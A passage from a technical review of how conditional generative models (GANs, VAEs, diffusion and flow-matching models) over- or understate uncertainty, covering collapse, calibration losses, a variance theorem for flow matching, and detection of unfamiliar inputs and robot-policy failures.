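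The two-image discriminator gave almost the same spread as the tuned reward, but its average image had about 1.5 times the squared error, so its spread was about 17% too small for its errors. With an eighth of the scanner data, the tuned-reward GAN gained 3.10 dB, which suggests its spread was about 5% too large.

The table also shows how a developer could choose a collapsed model by accident if they compared only single samples. The squared-error GAN is slightly worse than the GAN with the tuned reward on 32-sample averages, but it is 2.5 dB better on single samples because a single sample's error includes the generator's own variance.

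This is good evidence that the tuned reward prevents collapse and gives roughly the right total spread. It is weaker evidence about individual pixels, since the main results do not include coverage. Bendel and colleagues also say it is unclear how best to convey the uncertainty to radiologists, who may not gain much from pixel-by-pixel maps.

### How much variety is enough

Collapse is a lack of variety, so a large enough reward for variety will always prevent it. But the variance of the outputs may then depend more on the weight of the reward than on the data. The helper network of Yang and Perdikaris has this weakness because they set its weight λ by hand.

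Later papers that use the standard-deviation reward still tune it. In *Generative modelling for mass-mapping with fast uncertainty quantification* (2024), Whitney, Liaudat and colleagues use the reward when mapping dark matter from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and warn that collapse severely biases uncertainty estimates. *Generative imaging for radio interferometry with fast uncertainty quantification* (2025) applies it to radio telescope images and notes that a larger weight tends to give a larger variance. *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels* (2026) uses the same tuned reward and still describes collapse as the typical result of training on the adversarial loss alone.

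Lee and colleagues let the data determine the amount more directly. They generate several outputs for each input, compute their mean μ and variance v, and train on

(y − μ)²/(2v) + ½ · log v

The loss e/(2v) + ½ log v, where e is the average squared error and v is the predicted variance, is smallest when v equals e. If e is 4, for example, the loss is 2.00 at v = 1, 1.19 at v = 4 and 1.32 at v = 9. But e is measured on the training examples. If a network has memorized them, e is close to zero and minimizing the loss gives almost no spread, even if the errors on new inputs are large. A check on held-out data is therefore still necessary.

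The total variance doesn't determine how pixels vary together, even when it is right. To address this, *pcaGAN* (Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, 2024) adds two terms to the tuned-reward loss. For each training measurement, it generates a set of samples and finds the K directions in which they vary most. A direction is a pattern of changes across the whole image, such as one region brightening while another darkens. The first term favours directions along which the true image departs from the average sample. The second compares the variance along each direction with an estimate that includes the true image. Both terms take effect only after the generator's mean has settled.

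On simulated normal data with 10 to 100 dimensions, pcaGAN matched the true posterior better than the earlier method at every size. On MRI reconstruction from an eighth of the data, its 32-sample average was 0.5 dB more accurate. But each MRI image had about 2.4 million numbers, and memory limits meant that training could constrain only one principal component (K = 1), so most of the covariance had no direct constraint.

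### Diffusion models can also be overconfident

A diffusion model's samples usually vary at least somewhat with its noise, but their spread can still be too small. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (*Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, 2026) trained diffusion models on three inverse problems: MRI, a fluid-flow problem, and imaging an object from the waves it scatters. They measured calibration with Mira, a score that is 2/3 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. All the models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and further training with the usual loss did not correct their overconfidence.

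They then continued training with one of three added losses. Two were the energy loss and the CRPS summed over pixels. Both are proper scoring rules, but they may penalize a wrong spread only weakly. In the earlier CRPS example, a spread three times too small raised the score by only 16%. Remy and colleagues argue that the energy loss is especially insensitive to spread when the generator's mean is biased.

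The third loss turns TARP, the coverage test with reference points, into a training objective by penalizing the fractions it records when they are not uniformly distributed. A single rule for choosing reference points is not enough, because errors at different inputs can cancel. If coverage at the 50% level is 70% for one input and 30% for another, the average is 50%. Remy and colleagues therefore split the inputs at random and move the reference points differently in each group. If the new point changes the second input's coverage to 40%, the average becomes 55% and the error is visible. They prove that, with enough of these rules, the loss is zero only for the true posterior.

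On the fluid-flow problem, all three losses brought Mira into the range expected of a calibrated model. On wave scattering, Mira reached 0.68 with the coverage loss, 0.57 with the summed CRPS and 0.53 with the energy loss. On MRI, only the coverage loss reached the calibrated range. The coverage loss widened the spread by between 15% and 58% compared with further ordinary training. The accuracy of the average image did not change on two problems and fell by 0.8 dB on MRI.

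Mira is a useful independent check because none of the methods was trained on it, but other evidence is less favourable. On wave scattering, the average gap between stated and actual TARP coverage with the coverage loss was still 0.28, out of a maximum of 0.5. On MRI, the energy loss had the smallest gap, even though its Mira score indicated overconfidence.

The correction can also depend on the sampler. Remy and colleagues trained with 20 denoising steps. On MRI, the calibration did not hold when they sampled with 100 or 500 steps, and the corrected model scored worse than the one without the coverage loss. They suggest that part of the correction had compensated for the error of using only 20 steps, and recommend sampling with the same number of steps as in calibration.

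### Ignored noise in variational autoencoders

Conditional variational autoencoders can also ignore z, for a different reason. Passing information about y through z moves the encoder's distribution away from the prior, which the training loss penalizes. If the decoder can fit the outputs almost as well without z, the loss is lowest under posterior collapse, where the encoder returns the prior for every example and the decoder ignores z.

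The decoder usually has its own noise term, which makes it easier for the model to ignore the latent variable z. Suppose the decoder models y as normal with mean x + a·z and learned variance τ², and the true variance of y given x is 4. The model's total variance is a² + τ², so every split with a² + τ² = 4 fits the data equally well, including a = 0, where the noise term accounts for all the variation and z has no effect. Any inaccuracy in the encoder makes the splits that use z slightly worse, which favours a = 0. More flexible decoders, such as those that generate each pixel from the previous ones, can account for even more of the variation without z.

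Drawing z several times for the same input quickly shows whether the outputs have stopped varying. *MorphSeek* (2025), a paper on aligning medical images, uses ten draws per image pair and measures how much an overlap score varies. The score was 88.89% with a standard deviation of 0.00 for a collapsed model, and 90.42% with a standard deviation of 0.67 for a healthy one. The collapsed model's encoder noise had shrunk almost to zero, but other causes can produce the same symptom. An untuned model had a standard deviation of 3.75 but scored only 69.00%, so more variation is not necessarily better.

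Even without collapse, the basic recipe can understate the variance. If G returns the decoder's mean, x + a·z, then sampling z measures a² and leaves out τ². The next table shows how this affects 90% intervals when the true variance is 4.

| Decoder noise τ² | Variance from sampling z | Total variance | Coverage of 90% intervals from z alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 85% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 76% |
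| 3 | 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The user can correct this by adding a fresh normal draw with variance τ² to each output, or by adding τ² to the final variance. In the last row, z has no effect but the total is still correct, so posterior collapse need not make the variance wrong if the user includes the decoder noise.

Adding the decoder noise gives the right variance only if τ² is estimated from the data. As Lee and colleagues explain, training on plain squared error is equivalent to assuming normal noise with a fixed variance, and developers may choose that variance to balance the terms of the loss rather than to describe the data. If they fix τ² at 6 in this example, the best value of a is 0, and adding the decoder noise gives a variance of 6 instead of 4.

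## Why flow-matching models can give too much spread

Collapse leaves a generator with too little spread, but flow-matching models can have too much, as Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*. When such a model has not fully learned how the output depends on the input, its samples tend to vary more than the true outputs do, even if the input almost completely determines the output.

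The first example is a curve made of a slow wave and a fast one, with 103 slightly noisy training points. An ordinary regression network with early stopping learned the slow wave and smoothed over the fast one. The mean of a flow-matching model also smoothed over the fast wave, but the model's samples covered a wide band around that mean, and their distribution had roughly two peaks where the fast wave was missing.

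### How blurring across inputs becomes spread

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity y − z at states s = t·y + (1 − t)·z between noise z and output y. Neural networks usually learn broad trends before fine detail, so partway through training the predicted velocity varies too little between neighbouring inputs x.

1. For a single input, the best velocity at state s and time t is the average of y − z over all examples passing through s at that time.
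2. A network that blurs x with its neighbours averages over the neighbours' examples too.
3. A neighbour whose paths often pass through s supplies more examples there, so it gets more weight.
4. The resulting velocity field is the one that turns noise into a mixture of the neighbours' outputs.

In symbols, with w(x′) for the weight of neighbour x′ in the blur and p(s | x′) for the density of its paths at s,

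learned velocity at x = Σ w(x′) · p(s | x′) · v(s, t, x′) / Σ w(x′) · p(s | x′)

Suppose y is exactly +1 or −1 and alternates so quickly with x that the network blends the two equally. At t = 0.5 and s = 0.4, a path to +1 has velocity 1.2 and a path to −1 has velocity −2.8. The first started from z = −0.2 and the second from z = 1.8, which is about a fifth as likely under a standard normal. The average velocity, weighted by these likelihoods, is 0.53, so the sample moves up, toward +1. From s = −0.4 it would move down at the same speed. Half the samples end at +1 and half at −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At an input where y is +1, the true variance is 0 and the squared bias is 1.

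The weighting in step 3 is essential. A plain average of the two velocities would be −0.8, which points toward 0, so every sample would end at exactly 0 and the variance would be zero. Sharma and colleagues note that ordinary smoothing of the velocity would smooth the mean without adding the same variance.

### The variance theorem

In an idealized version of this blurring, Sharma and colleagues prove that the average learned variance is at least the average true variance plus the average squared bias of the learned mean. With ŷ for a sample from the model and y for a true output,

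E_x[ Var(ŷ | x) ] ≥ E_x[ Var(y | x) ] + E_x[ (E[ŷ | x] − E[y | x])² ]

For outputs with many components, the same inequality holds along every direction.

The proof uses the law of total variance to split the mixture's learned variance at x into the neighbours' average data noise and the variance of their true means. Averaged over all inputs, the first part equals the true data noise, so the second part is the excess. To compare this excess with the squared bias, we can split the true mean into patterns, such as waves of different frequencies, each of which the blur multiplies by a factor r between 0 and 1. A pattern whose average square is 1 then contributes (1 − r)² to the squared bias and 1 − r² to the excess variance. The excess variance minus the squared bias is therefore 2r(1 − r), which is never negative.

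For the alternating target, the numbers are as follows.

| Factor r | Samples with the correct value | Squared bias | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

As the network learns, the variance shrinks more slowly than the squared bias. When 90% of samples are correct, the variance is nine times the squared bias. The mean's expected squared error is the true variance plus the squared bias, so the theorem implies a spread/skill ratio of at least 1.

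The ratio is exactly 1 when the network has learned each pattern either completely or not at all. In that case, the network merges inputs into groups and samples from each group's pooled outputs. A true output from a random member of the group is exchangeable with those samples, so coverage is right on average over the group, though it can be wrong for every individual input. This may explain the good coverage in the experiments below, but the theorem is not about coverage.

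The idealized model assumes unlimited data and a network that blurs only across inputs, while fitting the dependence on s and t freely. It also needs three properties of the blur:

- The weights w are never negative and are the same at every s and t.
- Two inputs influence each other equally, after allowing for how common each is.
- No factor r is negative. With r = −0.5, the alternating target would have a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of only 0.75.

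The remaining conditions are technical, such as finite variances and starting noise that does not depend on the input.

Sharma and colleagues expect the first property to be least accurate near the end of the flow when data noise is low. By their rule of thumb, the average state must change little across the blurred neighbourhood relative to the standard deviation of s at a single input. With data noise of 0.05, that standard deviation falls from about 0.50 at t = 0.5 to 0.11 at t = 0.9, so the paths of neighbouring inputs separate. To see how much this matters, they fitted one shared set of weights to networks at three stages of training on a one-dimensional problem. The fit was good over much of the flow and worse near t = 1, but the final samples had very similar distributions.

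The inequality also holds only on average over inputs. If two inputs have the same mean but noise variances of 1 and 9, a blur that mixes them equally gives both a variance of 5, which is too small for the second.

### Tests on known functions

Sharma and colleagues tested whether smoothing causes the extra variance by smoothing the velocity field in three ways. They stopped training early, penalized changes in velocity across inputs, or replaced the network with kernel ridge regression, a classical method with an adjustable smoothness penalty. The four targets were a sum of two waves, a wave that oscillates faster toward one end, a narrow peak, and a step. In every case, the average learned variance fell as the smoothing weakened.

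Across all these settings, the correlation between average excess variance and average squared bias was 0.85, and most points lay near or above the line where the two are equal. This strongly supports the theorem's main prediction in one dimension. The neural networks received new data at every training step, so memorization cannot explain the result. But each point averages over all inputs, so the correlation does not show that the excess variance is largest where the error is largest.

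### Other methods absorb the same error

A regression network that predicts a normal distribution can also turn bias into apparent data noise. It trains on the same loss that Lee and colleagues use, so its predicted variance also comes to match its squared error, whatever causes the error. If the network blurs the alternating target, it too predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the same problem in an ensemble of such networks. Where the data had almost no noise but followed a hard-to-learn curve, the networks smoothed over the curve and overestimated the data noise. Their disagreement stayed low because they shared the same bias. Training several networks therefore does not always reveal that apparent data noise is really fitting error.

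The flow-matching model differs in the shape of its distribution. Sharma and colleagues compared it with four methods: a network that predicts a normal distribution, a network that switches off random units at prediction time (dropout), an ensemble of five networks, and a Bayesian network. The target was again a slow wave plus a fast one. For each method, they chose a training stage where the squared bias was between 0.45 and 0.50. Missing the fast wave completely would give 0.5, so every model had missed nearly all of it.

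The other four methods concentrated their predictions around the smoothed mean. The flow-matching model put much of its probability near the crests and troughs of the missing wave, where the true outputs are most common. Its coverage stayed near the stated levels throughout this stage of training, while the other methods' coverage was often far from them.

A rough calculation suggests that the distribution's shape alone could cause much of this difference. If a normal distribution were centered on the slow wave and had the correct pooled variance of 0.51, its 75% interval would contain the truth about 63% of the time, and its 90% interval about 99%. A user who reduces the flow's samples to a mean and variance and then builds normal intervals would get the same wrong coverage, so the flow has an advantage only when the user takes the intervals directly from the samples.

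### Coverage before and after overfitting

Sharma and colleagues then measured coverage on three kinds of practical task. In policy evaluation, the model predicts the total reward a simulated robot will collect after a given action, in three environments with 200,000 examples each. In cell perturbation, it predicts gene activity after a genetic change, an immune signal or a drug, on three datasets. In robot imitation, it predicts the next eight actions of a robot pushing a T-shaped block.

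Coverage on validation data was near or above the stated levels of 75%, 90% and 95% until the model began to overfit, and then it fell. Coverage on training data stayed at or above those levels throughout, so the problem cannot be detected from training data.

As with the memorizing network described earlier, the training loss is lowest when every sample for a training input ends at that input's one recorded output, so the samples have no spread. A flow-matching model can therefore have too much spread early in training and too little if training continues long enough.

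The coverage results are encouraging, but they have some limits:

- For the cell data, Sharma and colleagues split individual cells at random. The validation cells had therefore undergone the same perturbations as the training cells, and the test did not include new perturbations.
- For outputs with many components, they counted a true output as covered if it lay close enough to its nearest sample. This checks the samples as a group, not the variance of each component.
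- They marked the start of overfitting as the point where validation loss stopped improving by a set amount, which was 2% for policy evaluation, 0.01% for cells and 5% for the robot. A user who stops by a different rule might get different coverage.

Validation loss may also be an unreliable guide to coverage. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) trained generators other than flow-matching models on a version of the CRPS, and in some runs coverage worsened while validation loss was still falling. They decided when to stop training using a score that penalizes both wide intervals and outputs that fall outside them. It seems safer to track coverage on held-out data directly for flow-matching models too.

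### Flow-matching models that are too narrow

The same study by Greenbury and colleagues tests how general the extra variance is. They trained generators to imitate four physics simulators, three of fluids and one of reacting chemicals. The simulators are deterministic, as in the Burgers test, so any useful spread has to represent the model's own error. The flow-matching models worked in a compressed representation of the simulated fields, and the CRPS-trained generators worked on the fields themselves. The table shows the average gap between actual and stated coverage for a single forecast step.

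| System | Flow matching | CRPS training |
|---|---|---|
| Advection and diffusion | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Buoyant fluid flow | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Flow matching was well calibrated on the first system, but its intervals were too narrow on the other three. Compression was probably a major cause of the narrow intervals, because when Greenbury and colleagues trained generative models on the uncompressed fields, coverage was comparable to that of CRPS training. A decoder that loses detail makes nearly the same error in every sample, so the spread of the samples doesn't include that error. Sampling only z in a variational autoencoder similarly leaves out the decoder noise.

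Using few steps can also hide the extra variance. At t = 0 the ideal velocity is the mean output minus z, so a single step takes every sample to the mean. For the blurred alternating target, one step gives a variance of 0, two equal steps give about 0.39, and very many give 1. Greenbury and colleagues likewise found that fewer steps could reduce coverage with little change in accuracy. Kneissl and colleagues trace a related problem in diffusion models to the standard loss, which trains the network to predict only the average noise at each step. That is enough in the limit of many steps but may not be with few.

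*High-Dimensional Simulation-Based Inference in Latent Spaces* (Kühmichel, Radev and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage that was too low on one problem and too high on another. On slightly blurred pictures of clothing, a flow-matching model's 90% intervals contained the truth 83% of the time. On a problem with 2,080 unknowns, its 50% intervals had 99% coverage. But 1,792 of those unknowns were always zero, so any interval that includes zero covers them. The high coverage is therefore weak evidence that blurring adds variance.

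The hardest task was to generate a satellite photograph from a street map. A diffusion model trained directly on the images mostly produced generic vegetation and largely missed the street layout. Its 90% intervals had only 45% coverage. If its only error had been to mix together the distributions for different maps, its samples should have been as varied as the training photographs, with coverage near 90%. This was a single training run of a diffusion model, not a flow-matching model, but it suggests that the theorem's assumption of a flexible fit in s matters. An underfitted network can be overconfident if it also fails to learn what realistic outputs look like.

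### Blurring in diffusion models

In *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied how the same kind of smoothing affects the path from noise to output. In theory, the DDPM and DDIM samplers give the same distribution if they take enough steps. In experiments with small images and routes through a maze, the two disagreed most at inputs where the learned path departed furthest from an ideal denoising process. Results on a larger model of celebrity faces were noisier and less conclusive.

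More data did not remove this departure, and larger models reduced it only slightly, but the extra variance that Sharma and colleagues describe shrinks with training and data. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Pfrommer and colleagues measure whether a model is consistent with its own samples, and they caution that this consistency may be unrelated to whether the samples match the truth.

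Their theory also blends the velocities of nearby inputs, but with weights that depend only on the inputs and not on the state s. For an input halfway between two training inputs with outputs +1 and −1, this is the plain average from the earlier example, and all samples end at 0. Blurring inputs that have plenty of data may therefore add variance, while filling a gap between them may add none. (The next section covers inputs outside the training data.)

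With a diffusion model, the estimated variance can therefore depend on the sampler. A simple check is to run both samplers on the same input with many steps. If their variances differ by more than Monte Carlo error, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

### Separating misfit from data noise

On familiar inputs, a large variance from a flow-matching model can be a useful warning of error. In the policy-evaluation tasks, cases with larger variance also tended to have larger squared errors. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the variance reflects the model's own error. But some of the correlation could come from noise in the targets, since each was an average of only 20 simulated runs and noisier targets would raise both the variance and the squared error.

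It is impossible to tell from the samples alone whether the spread comes from noise in y or from model error. If y were a fair coin flip between +1 and −1 at every x, a perfect model would produce the same samples as the model that blurs the alternating target. No amount of training would reduce the spread for the coin flip, but a better model of the alternating target would predict y exactly.

More training or more data can help separate variance caused by blurring from real noise, because the variance from blurring should shrink while the real noise remains. Overfitting also shrinks the variance, but the error on held-out cases distinguishes it from real improvement. If the held-out error falls along with the variance, the model is probably learning real structure. If only the variance falls, the model is probably becoming overconfident.

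## Does the spread rise on inputs unlike the training data?

A generator's variance sometimes grows when the input is unlike anything in the training data, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Users therefore can't rely on a wide spread to show them when not to trust the mean. In a direct test on robot policies, checking the variance missed most of the failures that followed a change in the inputs.

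### What training leaves open

The training loss is an average over training inputs, so two generators that agree on those inputs get the same loss however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1, and the true output is standard normal at each of them. A generator that returns z throughout this range matches the true distribution exactly. The table shows three ways it could be extended continuously to inputs above 1.

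| Output for x above 1 | Standard deviation at x = 1 | At x = 1.5 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x · z | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (2 − x) · z | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

No amount of data between 0 and 1 favours one of these over another. The network's architecture and how it is trained determine which one the user gets.

For some networks, we can work out how the spread behaves far from the training data. One example is a plain ReLU network that takes x and z side by side as input. Each ReLU unit returns its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As x moves away in one direction, z's contribution to each unit becomes small relative to x's, so x alone usually determines which units are active. The network is then linear, with output a·x + b·z + c. Its mean keeps changing with x, but its variance settles at b², which was set without any training data from that region. The one-unit network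 described earlier, with output W(x + z), is the simplest case. If a final layer limits the output to a fixed range, such as the brightness range of a pixel, the spread can even shrink to zero as the outputs reach the limit.

Tsakonas and colleagues give a related argument for flow-matching models. The velocity field only has to be right at training inputs, and neural networks tend to learn functions that vary slowly. Tsakonas and colleagues prove that the velocity error changes by at most L·d between two inputs a distance d apart, where

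L ≤ 2K(M + |u|)

Here K is the fastest rate at which the velocity changes with the input, M is the largest speed, and u is the velocity along a straight path from noise to output. If K is small, the model's velocities at a slightly unfamiliar input are almost the same as at nearby familiar ones, so its samples should vary about as much. The bound loosens as d grows, so it explains why the spread changes little close to the training data, but not what happens far away. The spread may even vanish in gaps between training inputs, as in Pfrommer and colleagues' example of averaged velocities.

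### Where a rise would come from

In a Gaussian process, a classical regression method, the variance does rise away from the data. The method starts from a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a chosen length scale. Let v be the variance assumed before seeing any data. After one exact observation, the variance at distance d from it is

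variance = v · [1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)]

| Distance in length scales | Variance as a share of v |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

More observations lower the variance near them. Far from all observations, the variance returns to v and the predicted mean returns to the value assumed at the start.

In a Gaussian process, the rise in variance away from the data comes from the kernel, which encodes an assumption about how quickly the function can change. A kernel for periodic functions would give zero variance one full period from an observation, however long the period is. An ordinary conditional generator makes no such explicit assumption, so its user has no comparable reason to expect a rise.

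Even perfect learning would not guarantee that the spread rises on unusual inputs. In the earlier inverse problem with normal unknowns, the correct spread was the same for every measurement, even a measurement of 4, although only about one in 200 training measurements would be at least that large in absolute value. No number of samples from the generator would reveal that this measurement is unusual, but comparing it with the measurements in the training set would.

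### Hot spots in temperature maps

Tsakonas and colleagues tested several warning scores on a flow-matching model that forecasts surface temperature six hours ahead on a 64 × 64 grid. They created unfamiliar inputs by adding hot spots to regions that had always been cold. The altered maps look plausible as images but violate the physics of heat.

They also used a smaller problem in which the input is a point on a spiral, the output is the next ten points, and unfamiliar inputs lie off the spiral. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

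| Warning score | AUROC, hot spots | AUROC, spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output under the model | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Curvature of the path from noise to output | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Path curvature after special training | 0.99 | 1.00 |

This comparison doesn't include the variance of one model's samples. Tsakonas and colleagues state that this variance stays low on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't score it in their main tables or appendices. The likelihood and the curvature each describe a single path, and the ensemble score compares only the mean predictions of the three models, so none of them measures the spread over latent noise. The near-chance results for likelihood and curvature make it plausible that the model processes a map with a hot spot much like any other map, but they don't show whether the variance of its samples would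 rise.

The special training, called Diverging Flows, makes the network behave visibly differently just outside the training data. For each training pair, it works as follows:

1. Compute the usual target velocity u.
2. Alter the input in a few small steps, each in the direction that most increases the velocity error, without changing any component by more than a set amount ε.
3. Train the network on the original input as usual.
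4. Add a penalty unless the velocity error on the altered input exceeds the error on the original by a set margin.

In symbols, the penalty is

max(0, error on original − error on altered input + margin)

The penalty falls to zero once the gap is wide enough, so training doesn't push the two apart without limit. One version uses the size of the velocity error, and another uses the angle between the predicted velocity and u.

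After this training, paths stay nearly straight for familiar inputs but bend for altered ones. The warning score adds up how far a path strays from the straight line between its start and end. Tsakonas and colleagues set a threshold that at least 95% of ordinary temperature maps should pass, and only 1.6% of those with hot spots did. Forecast accuracy hardly changed, with a mean squared error of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ against 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ for ordinary training.

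These detection results are strong, but they depend on how the altered inputs are made. When Tsakonas and colleagues made them by applying image distortions to the maps, such as shearing or erasing blocks, the AUROC on hot spots fell to 0.73. It was 0.64 when they set ε too high, and about 0.7 when the margin for the size of the error was too small. On a task that turns handwritten digits into photographs of house numbers, image distortions worked better than the stepwise search. A user who has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs can't check in advance which choice will work.

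The training generalized to inputs far from the data. The weather model perfectly separated real temperature maps from clothing images, handwritten characters and pure noise, although it had trained only on small alterations. DiffPath, a separate detector that requires training a second model on the familiar inputs, reached 0.993 on the hot spots. The main advantage of Diverging Flows is therefore that one model both makes predictions and detects unfamiliar inputs. It still detects them from the shape of the path rather than the variance of the samples.

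### A direct test on robot policies

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) scores the variance. In its main simulated test, a diffusion policy trained on 50 demonstrations controls two mobile robot arms that close a box with three lids. The policy closed 91% of boxes whose sizes were within the training range, but only 41% of boxes outside it.

The policy plans 16 actions at a time, carries out four, and plans again. At each planning step, Agia and colleagues drew 32 plans and computed their variance. They summed these variances over each attempt and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful attempts with familiar boxes.

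They compared this with a measure of consistency over time. Successive plans overlap by 12 actions, and the measure compares the distribution of those actions in the old set of plans with their distribution in the new set. A robot about to pass an obstacle on the left should not plan to pass it on the right a moment later. The other scores in the table use the same kind of threshold. Denoising error measures how badly the network predicts noise added back to its own sampled actions, and input novelty measures how far the policy's encoding of the scene is from those in the successful attempts.

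| Score | Failures caught, new box sizes | False alarms, new box sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 28% | 0% |
| Consistency over time | 99% | 7% |
| Denoising error | 100% | 6% |
| Input novelty | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the variance and the consistency measure have different false-alarm rates. A lower threshold on the variance would have caught more failures but caused some false alarms. However, the test also favors the variance in one way. A failed attempt runs until the time limit, so its total contains more terms than that of a successful attempt that ends early. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that such totals recognize failures mainly by their length. Even with this advantage, the variance missed 72% of the failures.

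Failures were also hard to detect on boxes of familiar sizes, where the variance flagged a third of them and gave false alarms in 6% of successful attempts.

Agia and colleagues also tested a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. The variance detected six of ten failures and the consistency measure detected eight, each with one false alarm in ten successes. A difference of two attempts could easily be due to chance, so the simulated test is much better evidence.

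### Several good actions or one bad one

Agia and colleagues attribute the weakness of the variance to the number of valid actions. In another of their tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can approach it from several sides. The policy's samples vary a lot in both successful and failed attempts, so a high variance is little evidence of failure. The same problem arises with the robot that can pass an obstacle at −1 or +1.

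This explanation fits the box-closing task less well, because Agia and colleagues describe its actions as less varied. More likely, the sampled movements in that task were similar to one another but did not suit the new box. If so, the variance can be high when nothing is wrong and low when the policy is about to fail.

The consistency measure also misses many failures of the second kind. It caught only 44% of failures when a change led the policy to steadily pursue a wrong course, such as releasing a cloth before it reached the object to be covered. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot was making progress. Together the two caught 93%, but the false alarm rate was seven percentage points higher.

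Römer and colleagues address the first problem by replacing variance with entropy. Their system, FIPER, draws a batch of plans, divides the space of robot positions into small cells, and counts how many samples fall in each. A cell containing a share p of the samples adds −p · log₂ p to the entropy. Entropy depends on how many cells the samples occupy and how evenly, but not on how far apart those cells are. For the obstacle example, with cells 0.25 wide, variance and entropy compare as follows.

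| Sampled actions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.33 | 3 bits |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Variance is highest for the clean choice between two safe sides, while entropy is highest for the even spread, where many samples would steer too close to the obstacle. Neither is high in the last row, where every sample drives the robot straight into the obstacle.

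FIPER combines the entropy with a novelty score for the input. The novelty score compares the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful attempts. Their outputs are similar on familiar observations and tend to differ on new ones. The input to both networks is the policy's encoding of the camera images, which leaves out much of the detail that doesn't matter to the task. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the entropy and the novelty score, summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds.

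| Alarm rule, average of five tasks | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 92% | 56% |
| Novelty alone | 89% | 45% |
| Both together | 92% | 65% |

The combination mostly reduces false alarms, because it raises no alarm for new scenes that the policy handles well or for harmless variety in familiar scenes. When Römer and colleagues instead raised an alarm if either score was high, they caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes.

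Because it requires both scores, FIPER also cannot flag an unfamiliar input on which all the samples agree. It still caught 92% of failures in these five tasks, so the samples probably scattered at some point in most failed attempts. But the thresholds were low enough that entropy alone flagged 44% of successful attempts. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that FIPER's overall accuracy of 78% may be too low for uses such as an assembly line.

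Their results also show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. The consistency measure caught 9%, 35% and 49% of failures on three simulated tasks with several valid actions. One was the T-shaped block task, for which Römer and colleagues used robot attempts released by Agia and colleagues. Agia and colleagues had reported an accuracy above 90% on that task, averaged over failures and successes, while Römer and colleagues found 71%. One difference is that Römer and colleagues added up the score over recent steps only, which removes the advantage of long attempts. They did not test the variance itself, so only the argument about valid actions supports choosing entropy over variance.

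### An unfamiliar input is not always a wrong answer

The novelty score in the box-closing test flagged every attempt with a new box size, including the 41% that succeeded. It correctly detected unfamiliar boxes but did not separate the failures from the successes. Two studies of GANs illustrate the same distinction with one set of images.

Patel and Oberai (2020), in *GAN-based Priors for Quantifying Uncertainty*, report perfect detection of unfamiliar images. Their task is to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the unfamiliar images come from NotMNIST, a set of letters and other symbols that are not handwritten. The GAN learns to generate images together with their labels, starting from noise alone. To classify a test image, Patel and Oberai search for noise vectors z whose generated image matches it, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The search samples from

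p(z | test image) ∝ p_error(test image − generated image) · p(z)

where p_error is the assumed distribution of errors in the image and p(z) is the distribution of the latent noise. The labels generated from these z give the classification. The warning score is the distance between the test image and its most likely reconstruction, which is large when the GAN can't produce anything similar.

This is good evidence that a GAN can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't support the recipe. The score is a reconstruction error, not a variance, and Patel and Oberai infer z separately for each test image instead of drawing it from the prior. Their generator has to reproduce the input, whereas a conditional generator returns an output for any input.

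In an inverse problem where the measuring process is known, a user of a conditional generator could add a similar check by simulating the measurement that each sample would have produced and comparing it with the real one. If every sample misses the real measurement by more than its noise, something is wrong. The check would not detect invented detail in parts of the image that the measurement doesn't determine.

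In *The Efficacy and Generalizability of Conditional GANs for Posterior Inference*, Ray, Patel and colleagues (2022) estimated the mean and variance by sampling conditional GANs, and found that the GANs can still give reasonable results on inputs unlike their training data. One GAN infers an initial temperature pattern from temperatures measured later. They trained it on patterns shaped like MNIST digits, and it also gave reasonable results on NotMNIST symbols. Another, trained on heat flow through a material with one circular inclusion, gave reasonable results for two circles or an ellipse.

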